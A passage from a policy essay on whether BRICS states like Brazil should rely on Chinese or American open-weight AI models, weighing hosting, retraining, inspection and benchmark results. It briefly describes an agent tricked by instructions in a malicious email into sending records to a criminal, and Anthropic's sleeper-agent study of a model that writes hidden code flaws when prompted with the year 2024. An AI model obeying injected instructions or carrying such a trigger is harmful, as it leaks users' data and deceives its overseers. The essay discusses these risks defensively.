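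The chairs argued that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in hacking. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The two estimates are fairly close, and even the longer one leaves defenders little time. But refusing to use GLM-5.3 would not make a Brazilian bank safer, since criminals could download the model anyway.

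Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry into the company's use of Chinese AI politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. In their July letter, reproduced in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairs acknowledged that companies might choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

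### Whether users can protect themselves

The main technical reply to such warnings is that users can host, modify and inspect an open model. Hosting is the strongest part of that reply. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, and a server in Brasília would do the same. But an agent can still be tricked wherever it is hosted. If it follows instructions in a malicious email, it can send records to a criminal from a Brazilian server as easily as from a Chinese one. The hospital therefore also has to limit which files the model can open and where it can send data.

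Retraining can remove a model's censorship, though not always completely. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Can Rager and colleagues later tested a smaller version and found that it answered such questions as intended. When they compressed it to use less memory, some of the old refusals came back. Users with little money are the most likely to compress a model, so they have the most reason to repeat their tests on the version they will run.

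Being able to inspect the models is the weakest of these gains. An engineer can read source code line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers whose meaning researchers only partly understand. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has done this, but if one had, a ministry could easily miss it because its tests would have to include the right trigger.

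A buyer can still test the model on the tasks it needs done, as CAISI tested it on general tasks. BRICS members could share the cost of testing by writing common tests in Portuguese, Hindi and other languages, and could use the same tests on American models.

### American open models

The chairs said the United States had no open model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) described a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, also worried that the U.S. strategy of relying on the most advanced models was losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

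American open models do exist, and some are very practical. In its November 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared OpenAI's gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Test | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in several languages (MMMLU) | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 71.2% | 83.8% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 42.6% | 56.2% |
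| Cybersecurity exercises (Cybench) | 49.5% | 40.0% |

Kimi K2 Thinking, the Chinese model, was better than gpt-oss at most tasks but is far larger. It has a trillion weights, while the larger version of gpt-oss has 117 billion and runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. A university with only one such chip could not run Kimi at all. Users seem to have valued gpt-oss's smaller size. Kimi had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own.

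Both models are more than a year old, and Chinese companies have since published much stronger ones. A ministry that needs the best open model for programming would probably still choose a Chinese one. A small model from either country may be good enough for sorting letters or answering routine questions.

Members that use American models depend on their developers too. Those developers can stop publishing weights, as Chinese ones can, and sanctions make American hosts unreliable for Russia and Iran. Brazil doesn't face that problem and can use models from both countries. Amadeus AI, which had adapted Qwen, also worked with the Federal University of Goiás, Google DeepMind and others on Gaia, a version of Google's open Gemma 3 that they trained further on about 13 billion tokens of Portuguese. A team with its own text and tests can do the same with the next good model, whether it is Chinese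 or American.
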